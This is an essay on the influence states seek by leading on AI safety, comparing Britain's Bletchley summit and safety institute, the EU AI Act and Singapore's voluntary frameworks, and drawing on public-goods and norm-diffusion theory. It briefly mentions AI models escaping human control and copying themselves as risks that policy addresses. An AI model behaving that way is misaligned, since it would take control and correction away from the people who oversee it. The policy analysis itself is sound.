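# What states gain in influence and standard-setting by leading on AI safety

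## What is safety leadership, and what have Britain, the EU and Singapore done?

AI safety is the work of finding out how artificial intelligence can cause harm and preventing it. The harm may be ordinary, such as a hiring program unfairly rejecting good applicants, or extreme, such as a model helping someone build a weapon or escaping human control. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models, so few other governments have a leading laboratory to supervise. Some of these governments have sought influence over the technology's direction through safety work, and Britain, the European Union and Singapore each set out to be known for it.

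Safety leadership means being early, visible and recognised by others in work on AI safety, whether a state convenes other governments, tests models, passes laws or writes guidance. A state can do this and still change nothing abroad. Influence is a change in what other states or companies do, compared with what they would have done anyway, which is hard to establish. For example, Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025) observe in *Governing intelligence* that the principles in Singapore's guidance for companies (transparency, fairness, a role for human judgment) hardly differ from those that most other bodies endorse. If a neighbour publishes the same list, the resemblance alone doesn't show that Singapore influenced it, because the neighbour may have taken the list from the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI also served as the basis for the G20's,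 as Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) recount in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*.

A government might hope to turn leadership into four gains:

- Power over the agenda, which is the ability to decide which questions other governments discuss, and in what terms.
- Influence on other countries' rules and on technical standards.
- Access to frontier models, the models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. The most valuable form is pre-deployment access, permission to test a model before its developer releases it.
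- Trade or investment that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

A state can win one of these and miss the rest.

### Britain: a summit and an institute

Britain had a leading AI laboratory in London, DeepMind, and a policy of leaving AI to its existing regulators. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 increased doubts about that policy. On 1 and 2 November 2023 the government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The countries present agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the opportunities and risks of frontier AI, and Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security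 Institute in February 2025. Britain did not regulate the development of frontier models. The government elected in 2024 promised to do so but had not yet done it when *From Turing to Tomorrow* appeared.

An AI safety institute is a state body that examines advanced models and reports its findings to the government. Its staff give models tasks that would reveal dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and study safeguards against misuse. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the science and technology ministry and has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. It recently compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models. It found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of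 six to ten months through most of 2025. Such estimates can help ministers judge how long a dangerous capability will remain limited to a few companies.

The institute relies on companies' consent. At Bletchley, companies committed to letting it test their models before release, though no British law required them to.

### The European Union: guidelines, then a law

The EU also began with guidance. Its voluntary Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI of 2019 defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a binding law in 2021, and the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Golpayegani and colleagues explain that an EU regulation binds governments and private companies across the single market without further national legislation, whereas a text like the OECD's is a political commitment by governments. The Act's rules start to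 apply in stages, some of which the EU postponed in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation's preamble gives late technical standards and slow preparation in the member states as the reasons. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act will take full effect in August 2028.

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by use, and the duties increase with the risk. The tiers and examples below come from two European Commission guides, *AI Act* and *Scope and objectives*, and the dates come from European Parliament Research.

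| Tier | Examples | What the Act does | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring; scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases | Bans nine practices | February 2025 (the ninth, on "nudification" apps and child abuse material, from December 2026) |
| High risk | CV sorting, credit scoring, AI in robot-assisted surgery | Requires a conformity assessment before sale, and monitoring afterwards | December 2027 for listed uses; August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
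| Limited risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Requires disclosure that a machine is talking or made the content | August 2026, with a delay to December for some existing generators |
| Minimal risk | Most AI systems | Adds no duties | – |

Most of the Act's requirements apply to high-risk systems. Before a company sells a high-risk system such as a CV-screening tool in Europe, it will have to show that it has managed the tool's risks, used suitable data, kept documentation and made human oversight possible. For some products, an independent body will have to check this. The company will also have to enter the system in a public EU database and report serious incidents. A bank or employer that uses such a system will have duties too, including assigning a trained person to oversee it.

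Sorting by use works badly for a model that has no single use, and during the negotiations the member states and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks and go into many products, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. Their developers must document how the models work, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models that could pose what the Act calls systemic risks, such as enabling large cyberattacks or escaping human control, must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The chapter has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could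 impose fines under it only from August 2026.

*Article 2* of the EU AI Act covers anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers foreign providers and users of AI systems whose output is used in the EU. Lawmakers added this second rule partly to stop firms from sending European data abroad for processing and bringing back the result. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) thinks the rule could reach much further. In its view, one piece of AI-generated content made in India and shared on social media in Europe might bring the original provider under the Act. The Act has large exemptions for purely military, defence or national security uses, and for research and testing before a product reaches the market.

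The EU's maximum fines rise with a company's worldwide turnover. For a banned practice, the EU AI Act's *Chapter XII* sets the maximum at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For developers of general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Article 101* sets it at €15 million or 3%. A developer with €100 billion in worldwide sales could therefore be fined up to €3 billion, even if it earned only a small part of that in Europe.

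The Act mostly specifies results and leaves the methods open. Technical standards supply methods. They are documents in which experts agree, for example, how to test a product, what records to keep and what counts as a pass. Once the EU has officially cited a European "harmonised" standard, products that meet it are presumed to comply with the law. Companies may prove compliance some other way, though the Commission calls harmonised standards decisive for legal certainty. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, but the first, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

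### Singapore: voluntary frameworks

Singapore had no general AI law, and no sign of one coming, when Allen and colleagues surveyed its policy in 2025. It has instead published guidance and testing tools, mostly through the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which both regulates and promotes the digital economy. The agency was early to publish a Model AI Governance Framework, which it launched at the World Economic Forum in January 2019 and revised a year later. Allen and colleagues cite one study that found only the United States had official documents on AI governance in 2016, and another that counted more than 200 sets of guidelines and policies from public and private bodies by 2023. Singapore followed with AI Verify, a toolkit companies can use to test their own systems, in 2022 and a framework for generative AI in 2024. Its newest framework, from January 2026, covers AI agents, systems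 that take actions such as changing a customer database or making a payment. It advises companies to limit what an agent can access and to set the points at which a human must approve its actions. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a release from the country's digital ministry, Singapore also has an AI Safety Institute and leads the working group on AI governance of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states.

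### Leadership as a stated aim

All three governments put the ambition in writing. Five months before the Bletchley summit, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that he wanted Britain to be "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. He was speaking to technology investors and founders, and said he wanted to make Britain the best country in the world for their business. In the same speech he announced the summit, £100 million for a safety taskforce, and a promise from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic of early or priority access to their models. Britain therefore aimed from the start to shape the agenda, gain access to models and attract investment. It also aimed to lead on regulation, but Sunak's government later chose not to write any for frontier developers.

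The AI Act includes the aim of leadership in its legal text. Its preamble, in the European Commission's *Recital 8*, links the law to the goal of the EU "being a global leader in the development of secure, trustworthy and ethical AI". The Commission's *Scope and objectives* is more direct, listing among its international goals that agreements between countries should align with the EU's approach. That is a claim to influence in the strict sense, and it goes well beyond the Commission's other hope that Europeans will buy more AI if they trust it.

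Singapore links AI leadership to attracting business. In its *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023), the Government of Singapore plans to use good infrastructure and a trusted environment to make the country "a credible leader and preferred site for AI development, deployment, and adoption". By its 2026 update of the strategy, the government considered itself established as a credible partner on AI governance. Smart Nation Singapore's *National AI Strategy* page describes work with the United States and other governments to shape norms, and the International Science Council (2026) also interprets the country's recent frameworks as efforts to shape norms. Allen and colleagues think the 2019 launch was meant both to show that Singapore was open for business and to claim an early role in AI governance.

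These texts are good evidence of motive but poor evidence of results, because each government was also promoting itself. Britain claims the first AI safety institute, the EU the first comprehensive AI law, and Singapore the first full guide to deploying AI agents. Even if these claims are true, they don't show whether anyone followed.

### Why compare these three

Britain, the EU and Singapore used different means, so comparing their records can help show which means brought which gain. Britain could invite people and test models, but it had no binding law for frontier developers. The EU has such a law and can shut companies out of its large market. Singapore has neither a binding law nor a large market. Allen and colleagues suggest that a small country that imports most of its technology has good reason to avoid hard rules, since these might clash with those of the United States, the EU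 or China. If foreign companies change their conduct only under legal threat, the EU should have gained a good deal and the other two very little. If other countries have adopted Singapore's guidance in their rules, they did so for reasons other than compulsion.

Comparing Britain, the EU and Singapore is far from a clean experiment. DeepMind was in London long before the summit, and Singapore was a financial hub before it had an AI framework, so either country might have drawn laboratories and investors without a safety policy. Their methods also overlap, since Singapore has a testing institute and the EU wrote voluntary guidelines before it wrote a law. The larger difficulty is that all three chose to lead, so comparing them with one another can suggest which approach gained more, but not what leading added. That requires comparing them with states that stayed out, or that got the same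 access and investment by other means.

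## Why might safety work pay the state that does it?

A state that does safety work pays for all of it but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose British testers find a flaw that lets a model help someone make a weapon, and the developer fixes it. People in Brazil are then safer too, though Brazil paid nothing. Economists call such a benefit a public good because no one can shut others out of it and one country's safety doesn't reduce another's. Governments tend to provide too little of such goods because each would rather let another pay. Britain, the EU and Singapore took on the work voluntarily anyway, and all three wrote that they expected something in return.

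### A public good with a private reward

An impure public good benefits everyone and also gives its provider something that others do not share. Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, modelled a buyer whose purchases yield two outputs at once, one private and one public. The buyer stops buying when the price of one more unit equals what the two outputs are worth to that buyer:

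*p = βvₓ + γv_z*

Here *p* is the price, *β* and *γ* are the amounts of private and public output that one unit yields, and *vₓ* and *v_z* are what the buyer would pay for a little more of each. The equation omits the value to everyone else, so the buyer usually buys too little. A larger private output per unit gives the buyer a reason to buy more. When *β* is zero, the equation describes an ordinary public good.

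Suppose, for illustration, a piece of safety work costs a state 10 and gives every state, including that one, a benefit worth 6. For two states, the total benefit is 12, so the work is worth doing. But either state would lose 4 by paying for it alone, so neither acts. If the recognised leader also gets a private benefit worth 5, perhaps from early access to models or new investment, it receives 11 for its 10, so it acts.

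A second state then has to decide whether to do its own safety work. If the two leaders must split the private benefit, each gets 8.5 from its own work (6 plus 2.5), which is less than the work's cost of 10. The table shows each state's net gain, including the 6 it receives from any work the other does.

| | B does the work | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A does the work** | A 4.5, B 4.5 | A 1, B 6 |
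| **A does nothing** | A 6, B 1 | A 0, B 0 |

Only one state acts, and it does worse than the one that stays idle. Each would act if the other didn't, but would much rather leave the work to the other. The two would gain most in total if both did the work (9 rather than 7), yet neither has a reason to join once the other has started. Cornes and Sandler found a similar pattern in their model, where two people with identical tastes and incomes can settle into a stable arrangement in which one supplies most of the public good and the other takes an "easy ride." So if one government leads on safety and a similar one does not, the leader may just have moved first and need not care more about safety.

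The outcome depends heavily on the assumption that leaders must split the reward. If each could keep a private benefit of more than 4, both would act. Cornes and Sandler also describe cases in which the private output becomes more valuable as the public output grows, so one party's contribution can lead another to contribute more. A testing institute might fit this description if it learns more by comparing its results with those of institutes abroad, but the prestige of being first clearly doesn't.

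Cornes and Sandler use NATO as their example of such a change. In the 1960s the alliance relied on nuclear deterrence, which protected all members at once, so an ally could spend less when the others spent more. Conventional forces bring more private benefit, since a country can move its troops back to its own border. Under the doctrine of flexible response, which Cornes and Sandler date to 1973, the allies planned to meet an attack with conventional forces before turning to nuclear ones, so each ally now needed forces of its own. The theory predicted that allies would then cut their spending less when others raised theirs, and might even raise it too. Sandler and a colleague tested this prediction on nine allies and found strong support for it. Climate policy can also bring private benefits, because cutting greenhouse gases often cleans the local air. *The Private Provision of International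 Impure Public Goods* describes one game-theoretic study in which counting such local benefits improved the outcome of climate negotiations.

The reward may also depend on someone else's consent. If the probability of consent is *q*, the leader expects a return of 6 + 5*q* on the 10 it puts in, so it gains by acting only when *q* is above 0.8. When *q* is 0.5, it expects 8.5, the same as a leader that has to share the reward. This matters most for Britain, whose institute tests models before release only because companies agree to it. The state has to hire testers before it knows whether the companies will keep their word.

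This does not prove that a state leading on AI safety expects a reward. A government that feared AI enough to value the work at 11 instead of 6 would fund it even without any private benefit.

### Market size

A government with a large market can change what foreign companies do without asking their governments. The EU is the usual example, and the spread of its rules beyond its borders without coercion is known as the Brussels effect. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, sets out five conditions for it:

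- **A large market.** Foreign firms adjust when access is worth more than the cost of compliance. An EU directive on scrapping old cars changed what Japanese and Korean manufacturers did, but had little effect on American ones, which sold almost no cars in Europe.
- **Regulatory capacity.** The government needs expert staff and the power to punish, above all by shutting firms out. Bradford thought that fast-growing Asian economies would take time to build this.
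- **A preference for strict rules.** A firm that meets the strictest rule usually meets the laxer ones too, so a lax rule has nothing to export.
- **Targets that cannot move.** Consumers stay where they are, whereas capital can leave. A European tax on financial transactions might only push trading to other financial centres.
- **Products or practices that firms cannot profitably split.** A firm applies the European rule everywhere when running two versions is illegal, technically hard or too expensive. Companies cannot complete a global merger country by country, for example, so the strictest competition authority decides for everyone.

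A big market, capable regulators, strict rules and immobile consumers are enough to make foreign firms obey European rules in Europe. The rules spread beyond Europe (the de facto effect) only if those firms then find it cheaper to follow them elsewhere too. This can lead other governments to pass similar laws (the de jure effect), because exporters that have already paid to comply often lobby at home for the same rules so that their domestic rivals have to pay as well.

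In Bradford's theory, the stricter rule prevails even if it arrives later, and being first is not among the five conditions. She writes that the United States set the world's consumer and environmental standards until the 1980s, then lost that position when Europe adopted tighter ones. According to Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, some EU policymakers spoke of a race to regulate AI, believing that early regulators would have wide influence. An early start might still help with de jure influence, since governments looking for a model law can only copy one that exists.

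The EU also gained influence without needing to aim for it. Bradford thinks its power over foreign firms arose largely as a by-product of building a single market. In a later interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021), she lists what the EU gains from that power: fairer competition for European firms that already bear the cost of the rules, more legitimacy for those rules, and a foreign policy tool for the Commission, which has few others.

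People use "the Brussels effect" loosely, and Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates four things that the phrase can mean:

- **Extraterritorial application.** An EU law itself puts duties on companies abroad whose actions have effects in Europe.
- **Legislative emulation.** Another country's legislature adopts a significant part of the EU law.
- **De facto corporate adoption.** Companies choose to follow the EU rule in their operations worldwide.
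- **Adoption in international agreements and standards.** The EU gets its approach into a treaty or a technical standard, and other countries then apply that.

Extraterritorial application and corporate adoption need different evidence. A law's wording is enough to prove that it applies abroad, though this matters only if the law is enforced. Proving corporate adoption requires finding companies that follow European rules where nothing obliges them to. Greenleaf points out that the EU's data protection law, often the leading example, owes much of its fame to countries that copied it rather than to the market mechanism that Bradford's theory mainly explains.

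If the theory is right, firms should apply EU rules worldwide if they sell a lot in Europe and cannot cheaply split their products, but not otherwise. The same company might therefore apply some EU rules worldwide and others only in Europe. A developer that trains one model for the whole world would find it wasteful to document and test it only for Europe, but it could easily show only Europeans a notice that they are talking to a machine. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected this kind of uneven result when they applied the theory's conditions to the draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*.

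### Convening and persuasion

A state without a large market can still gain influence by hosting meetings. Suppose thirty governments want to coordinate on AI and would accept any of several forums. Each wants to be where the others are, so one credible invitation can settle which forum they use. Such a meeting is a focal point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. The host picks the guests, proposes the agenda and usually writes the first draft of any joint text. The guests then amend that draft, which is easier than starting again, so much of the host's framing remains.

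*Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) notes that OECD members supply most of the committee chairs and secretariats in the two main international standards bodies, and that a secretariat gives its holder chances to set the agenda. Summits are looser than standards committees, because guests can sign a vague text and go home, and another country may host the next one. Hosting a summit therefore seems to bring influence only if the states that matter attend, they find the host acceptable, and something carries on the work afterwards.

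*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives an example of work that continued after an agreement was signed. Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. The first Geneva Convention followed, which protected medical staff and the wounded in war. The committee then taught the new rules to soldiers and publicised violations. The convention would probably have mattered less if the committee had dissolved after the signing.

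Dunant is one of Finnemore and Sikkink's "norm entrepreneurs", people who persuade others to accept a new standard of proper behaviour. Their theory is the best available account of how a small state could persuade larger ones, although most of their entrepreneurs are individuals and campaign groups rather than states. In the first of its three stages, entrepreneurs name a problem and describe it dramatically, find an organisation to work from, and win over some states. In the second, the "norm cascade", enough states have joined that others follow quickly because they want to belong and to be well thought of. In the third, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

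Women's suffrage spread this way. Twenty states had adopted it by 1930, 82 years after the Seneca Falls convention, and some 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years, including countries with no domestic pressure for it. The pioneers were New Zealand, Australia and Finland, and Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that cascades rarely start before about a third of states have adopted a norm. The campaign against landmines had the support of about sixty states, roughly a third, in May 1997, and more than 120 backed the treaty that December.

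"International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" tentatively suggests that a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before about a third of states adopt it, and notes that no theory yet explains why tipping occurs. Which states join also matters. The paper calls a state "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it, as with countries that made landmines. Britain and France made them and came to support a ban in 1997, which may have helped start the norm's rapid spread. The norm spread even though the United States refused to join.

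For frontier AI, the critical states are the United States and China. A landmine ban saves lives in each country that obeys it, even if others don't. But a dangerous model from a country that refuses the norm can reach people everywhere, so sixty willing governments without frontier developers would achieve much less than they could with landmines. A norm's subject also affects how easily it spreads. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research finding that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to harm is short. On that reasoning, a norm against AI-made abuse images of children should spread more easily than one against letting a model escape human control, where the victims are still hypothetical.

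If hosting a conference brings a state influence, other governments should use its terms and priorities in documents they write after it has left the chair. The state gained little beyond a successful conference if each new host changes the subject.

### Expertise that others need

Governments also listen to people with useful expertise. Finnemore and Sikkink describe how, during the clean-up of the Mediterranean, ecologists persuaded governments to set up new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists, who kept giving the same advice. Expertise also helps explain why governments borrow EU law. Bradford says that a country with few skilled officials can in effect outsource regulation to a more experienced body, and that the EU helps by offering technical assistance.

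A testing institute's knowledge gives its state influence only if the knowledge is scarce, others trust it, and the institute can keep it up to date. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Findings on a model's hacking skills lose value when a stronger model arrives, so the institute must keep getting access to new models from companies that can refuse and whose home government may have its own view on whether they should agree.

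An institute also faces a trade-off in how it uses what it learns. If it publishes its methods, it earns a reputation and everyone becomes safer, but other governments can use those methods without coming back to it. If it keeps results within its own government, ministers gain an advantage, but foreigners have less reason to be grateful. In the terms of the example, publishing raises the 6 and may lower the 5. An institute can avoid this trade-off only if its staff can do things that readers of its papers cannot.

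If a state's AI safety institute gains influence through its expertise, we would expect companies to delay or change models because of its findings, and other governments to ask for its help even when they could get advice elsewhere. A long list of tests would show only that the institute is active.

### Early entry into standards bodies

Voluntary technical standards drafted by engineers can end up in the laws of many countries, because World Trade Organization rules oblige members to base regulations that affect market access on international standards whenever possible. Büthe and Mattli attribute about 80% of international product standards to two private organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

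In both bodies, committees settle a standard's scope and basic principles before its details. They do not reopen settled points unless members reject the whole draft. Each country has one vote at the end, but by then little is left to change. Committees can also overrule objections made without a technical reason. A country therefore needs to hear about a proposal early, send people who understand it, and have them present the same position. If two experts from one country contradict each other, the committee has no national position to accommodate.

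Büthe and Mattli think Europe's domestic institutions suit this process better than America's. Most European countries have one national standards body, which passes news to firms and works out a common position. The United States has hundreds of competing organisations, which treat news from ISO and IEC as a membership benefit. In 2001 and 2002, to test the idea, they surveyed standards managers in five industries, including chemicals and medical devices, in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain. They received 1,385 responses.

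The results were consistent with this. By the public enquiry stage, the last at which firms can influence the text, 83% of European firms typically knew about a forthcoming standard that affected them, against fewer than 70% of American firms. First drafts were also closer to what European firms already did. Most firms on both sides called early involvement important to their success (79% in Europe, 73% in the United States). After allowing for size, exports and other differences, European firms were about seven percentage points more likely than American ones to take part "often". European firms also liked the system better, and 93% of them thought that standards should be developed primarily at the international level, against 52% of American firms.

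Büthe and Mattli conclude that state power is a poor substitute for well-suited institutions. In *The New Global Rulers*, they apply the same argument to private rule-making more widely, saying that influence comes from timely information and speaking with a single voice, not from economic power. The survey doesn't fully support this claim. Europe and the United States were about equally powerful, as the survey's argument requires, so the comparison shows that organisation matters between equals, but not that a well-organised small country can beat a badly organised large one. The survey is also more than twenty years old, relies on firms' self-reports, and did not cover software.

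Even so, it suggests that a government can host summits and run a good testing institute and still have no influence on standards if it sends delegates to the committees late or not at all. If this account is right, international AI standards should resemble the proposals of whoever arrived early with a common position, whatever their government's reputation for safety.

### Why leadership might bring nothing

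A sceptic could accept that all four routes exist and still argue that power decides the outcome. Realist political scientists hold that international rules reflect the interests of strong states. Büthe and Mattli cite Stephen Krasner's argument that cooperation may benefit everyone while most of the gain goes to the powerful. Bradford cites Daniel Drezner, who expects common rules when the great powers agree and rival standards when they don't. On this view, a middle power leads only where the great powers already agree or don't much care, and they would have reached the same result without it.

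Bradford replies that markets can spread the stricter rule even while great powers disagree, and that foreign governments can do little about it, because trying to outdo the EU would leave them with even stricter rules than the ones they disliked. Recent events cast doubt on the second claim. According to World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind*, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked tariff relief to changes in Europe's digital rules. In April 2026 another American official blamed "90 percent of issues" in AI cooperation on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. The EU has since postponed much of the AI Act.

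It is hard to say how far American pressure caused the delay. The EU's official reasons were late standards and slow preparation, and both problems were real. World Commerce Review argues that the sequence of events suggests other causes as well, but adds that the pressure had support in member states and inside the Commission. Bradford predicted in 2014 that the main limits on EU power would come from within the EU. Both Washington and many Europeans wanted the postponement, so it fits her theory about as well as it fits Drezner's.

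Claiming leadership may provoke resistance. University of Southampton's *Trump’s EU foreign policy, implicated scholarship and the ‘Brussels Effect’* suggests that academic talk of a Brussels effect contributed to transatlantic hostility. In the numerical example, the leader's net gain was only 1, so a little retaliation would turn it into a loss.

Other countries can copy a leader's safety work without giving it anything in return. A country that adopts Singapore's AI guidance or the EU's definitions saves itself the work of writing its own. The leader gains only if being copied brings it some other benefit, such as easier exports for companies that already comply. That benefit is a stronger reason to lead for a state with many AI exporters than for one with few.

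Influence can also run both ways. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, argues that governments facing an uncertain technology watch one another and borrow what seems to work, with no one in charge. He thinks this describes AI better than the Brussels effect does, partly because the AI Act leaves so much undecided. If he is right, similar laws would be a sign of shared learning, and the EU would revise its rules in response to experience abroad about as often as others revise theirs in response to Europe's. Crum places the two theories on one spectrum, with the Brussels effect at the extreme, so signs of some European influence abroad would not settle which is right.

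Finally, states may want to be seen as leaders on safety more than they want to do the work. Finnemore and Sikkink think that leaders sometimes follow norms so that others will think well of them, and that states unsure of their standing should be the most eager to do so. They cite research suggesting that some developing countries bought advanced weapons more for status than for fighting. The same could happen with safety institutes. In the earlier example, suppose a state can win the private benefit of 5 with an announcement that costs 1. It gains 4, compared with 1 for doing the work, and nobody gets the 6. This temptation is stronger when outsiders find it harder to tell a working institute from one that exists in name only.

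### How to test for influence

The main test of a state's influence is what other states and companies would have done without it. Useful evidence includes what a government was planning before the supposed leader acted, and what similar governments did without any contact with that leader. Distinctive details in a law are also evidence of influence, and much stronger evidence than widely shared principles such as fairness. If a foreign law sets its threshold for powerful models at 10^25 operations, as the AI Act does, its drafters probably consulted the AI Act.

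How much others gave up to follow a state also helps show how strong its influence was. A government that signs a declaration has usually given up little, whereas one that amends a law has used time and political support, and a company that delays a model loses sales. A company that follows European rules only in Europe may be doing so just to sell there. This measure can miss real influence, though. Governments that adopt a host's vocabulary because everyone else uses it give up almost nothing, but the host has still changed how they talk about the problem.

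A gain should also last. One test is whether it survives a change of government in the leading state or in a country that followed it, since an arrangement between two leaders may end when either leaves office. Another is whether it survives a stronger state's objection. If the United States objects to a rule or to a company's cooperation with foreign testers, and the company continues anyway, the leading state has influence that doesn't depend on US approval. If the company stops, the leading state still benefited for a time, but the United States controlled that benefit. Some gains are too recent to judge. For example, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only a few months, so it is too early to tell whether they will keep complying when it becomes expensive.

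## Did the Bletchley summit let Britain set the international agenda?

Britain largely decided what governments discussed about frontier AI for a little over a year. At the Bletchley summit of November 2023, the United States and China endorsed the same warning about catastrophic harm, and the next summit, which Britain co-hosted, kept to the subject. France and India hosted the summits after that and put other subjects first. Two results of Bletchley outlasted Britain's time as host: a scientific report that many governments still back, and promises by AI companies to say in advance which risks they would refuse to take.

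### A narrow subject and a wide guest list

AI policy in 2023 covered everything from biased hiring software to copyright, but Britain chose a narrower agenda for the summit. As O'Sullivan explained in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), it would deal with the most powerful systems and two of their risks: misuse by people, for example to design bioweapons, and behaviour that humans could neither understand nor control. As background reading, the government published a discussion paper on frontier risks and a guide to safety processes for developers in the week before the summit. At its request, seven companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published their own safety policies.

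According to the UK government's summary, participants disagreed about which risks should come first, and many wanted governments to treat existing harms such as bias, crime and election disinformation as urgently as frontier risks. Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, made the same point in a speech at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day. She argued that a pensioner who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm faces a threat that is existential for him. The guests got some of these concerns into the documents, but they were amending a British draft about frontier risk.

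Sunak's invitation to China drew criticism from within his own party. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, urged him to withdraw it. Sunak replied in a speech on 26 October that there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers. China sent a vice-minister, and Sunak appears to have withstood the controversy, according to Gill's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment piece for the Institute for Government, a London think tank.

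Twenty-eight countries, including Britain, and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day of the summit, so diplomats must have settled most of it beforehand. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentional or not, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to keep meeting. The declaration created no duties, which helps explain why countries as different as the United States, China, Kenya and Saudi Arabia could all sign such strong language.

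A second agreement, on testing, was more demanding and had fewer backers. The UK government's summary says that "a number of countries" agreed with the companies that states should test new models before release. The published list has ten countries and the EU, but not China. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, credits Britain with persuading China, Brazil, India and Indonesia to sign the testing commitment too, which seems to confuse the two documents. Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank whose staff had helped Britain with the summit, called the result "a major diplomatic achievement". Getting China to acknowledge the risks in a joint text was an achievement, but China made no promise about testing.

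### What would have happened without Bletchley

Two days before the summit opened, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to tell the US government about their training runs and safety tests. The same day, the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, released a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Harris then used her London visit to announce an American safety institute. Gill mentions a debate at the time about whether the United States had upstaged Britain.

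Cuéllar thinks the summit spurred both the order and the code, but the dates suggest it had a smaller effect. The G7 launched its work, the Hiroshima Process, in May 2023, as TechCentral reported, and Sunak announced his summit in June. The White House obtained voluntary safety promises from leading American companies in July. The summit's November date may have hurried officials in Washington and the G7 capitals, but they would probably have produced something similar without it. The G7 code addresses many of the same risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves.

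So rich democracies would have discussed frontier risk in late 2023 anyway. Britain added China and about a dozen developing and middle-income countries to the discussion, commissioned a common scientific report, and started a series of meetings that other governments agreed to host. The American order had far more legal force than anything agreed at Bletchley, but it lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

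### Sixteen companies in Seoul

Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit of May 2024 with South Korea, so the summit shows little about whether the agenda could survive without Britain. Its main result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted. The companies included the big American developers, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates.

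Each company promised to do the following:

- Define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable.
- Explain how it would keep its models below those thresholds.
- Refuse to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so.
- Publish a framework covering all this before the next summit, in France.

This changed little for some companies. Anthropic had already published a policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI had followed that December. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are better evidence of influence, because all three published their frameworks in early February 2025, in the last days before the deadline. The deadline is probably why three competitors published at the same time. Several other signatories missed it, and no one could penalise them.

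The companies set their own thresholds and can change them, so a published framework is weaker than an outside limit, but legislators can build on it. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and to follow them. The idea of publishing frameworks came from companies and independent evaluators, and Britain and South Korea got firms on three continents to commit to it.

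### The scientific report

At Bletchley the governments asked for a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. It became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version appeared just before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, before the Delhi summit. About a hundred experts contributed to each full edition, with advice from a panel nominated by some thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN.

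Gill compares the arrangement to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but the procedures differ greatly. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, whereas Bengio's writers have the final word on their text and make no policy recommendations. This lets them work quickly in a field where evidence goes out of date within months, but it means no government has agreed to the findings.

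The International AI Safety Report has stayed closer to Bletchley's original subject than anything else that came out of the summit. It covers malicious use and loss of control, as well as the wider effects, such as those on jobs, that many of the guests had wanted to discuss. Britain provides the report's secretariat, so it keeps a role whichever country hosts the summit. Researchers have built on the report elsewhere, notably in the Singapore Consensus, a list of safety research priorities.

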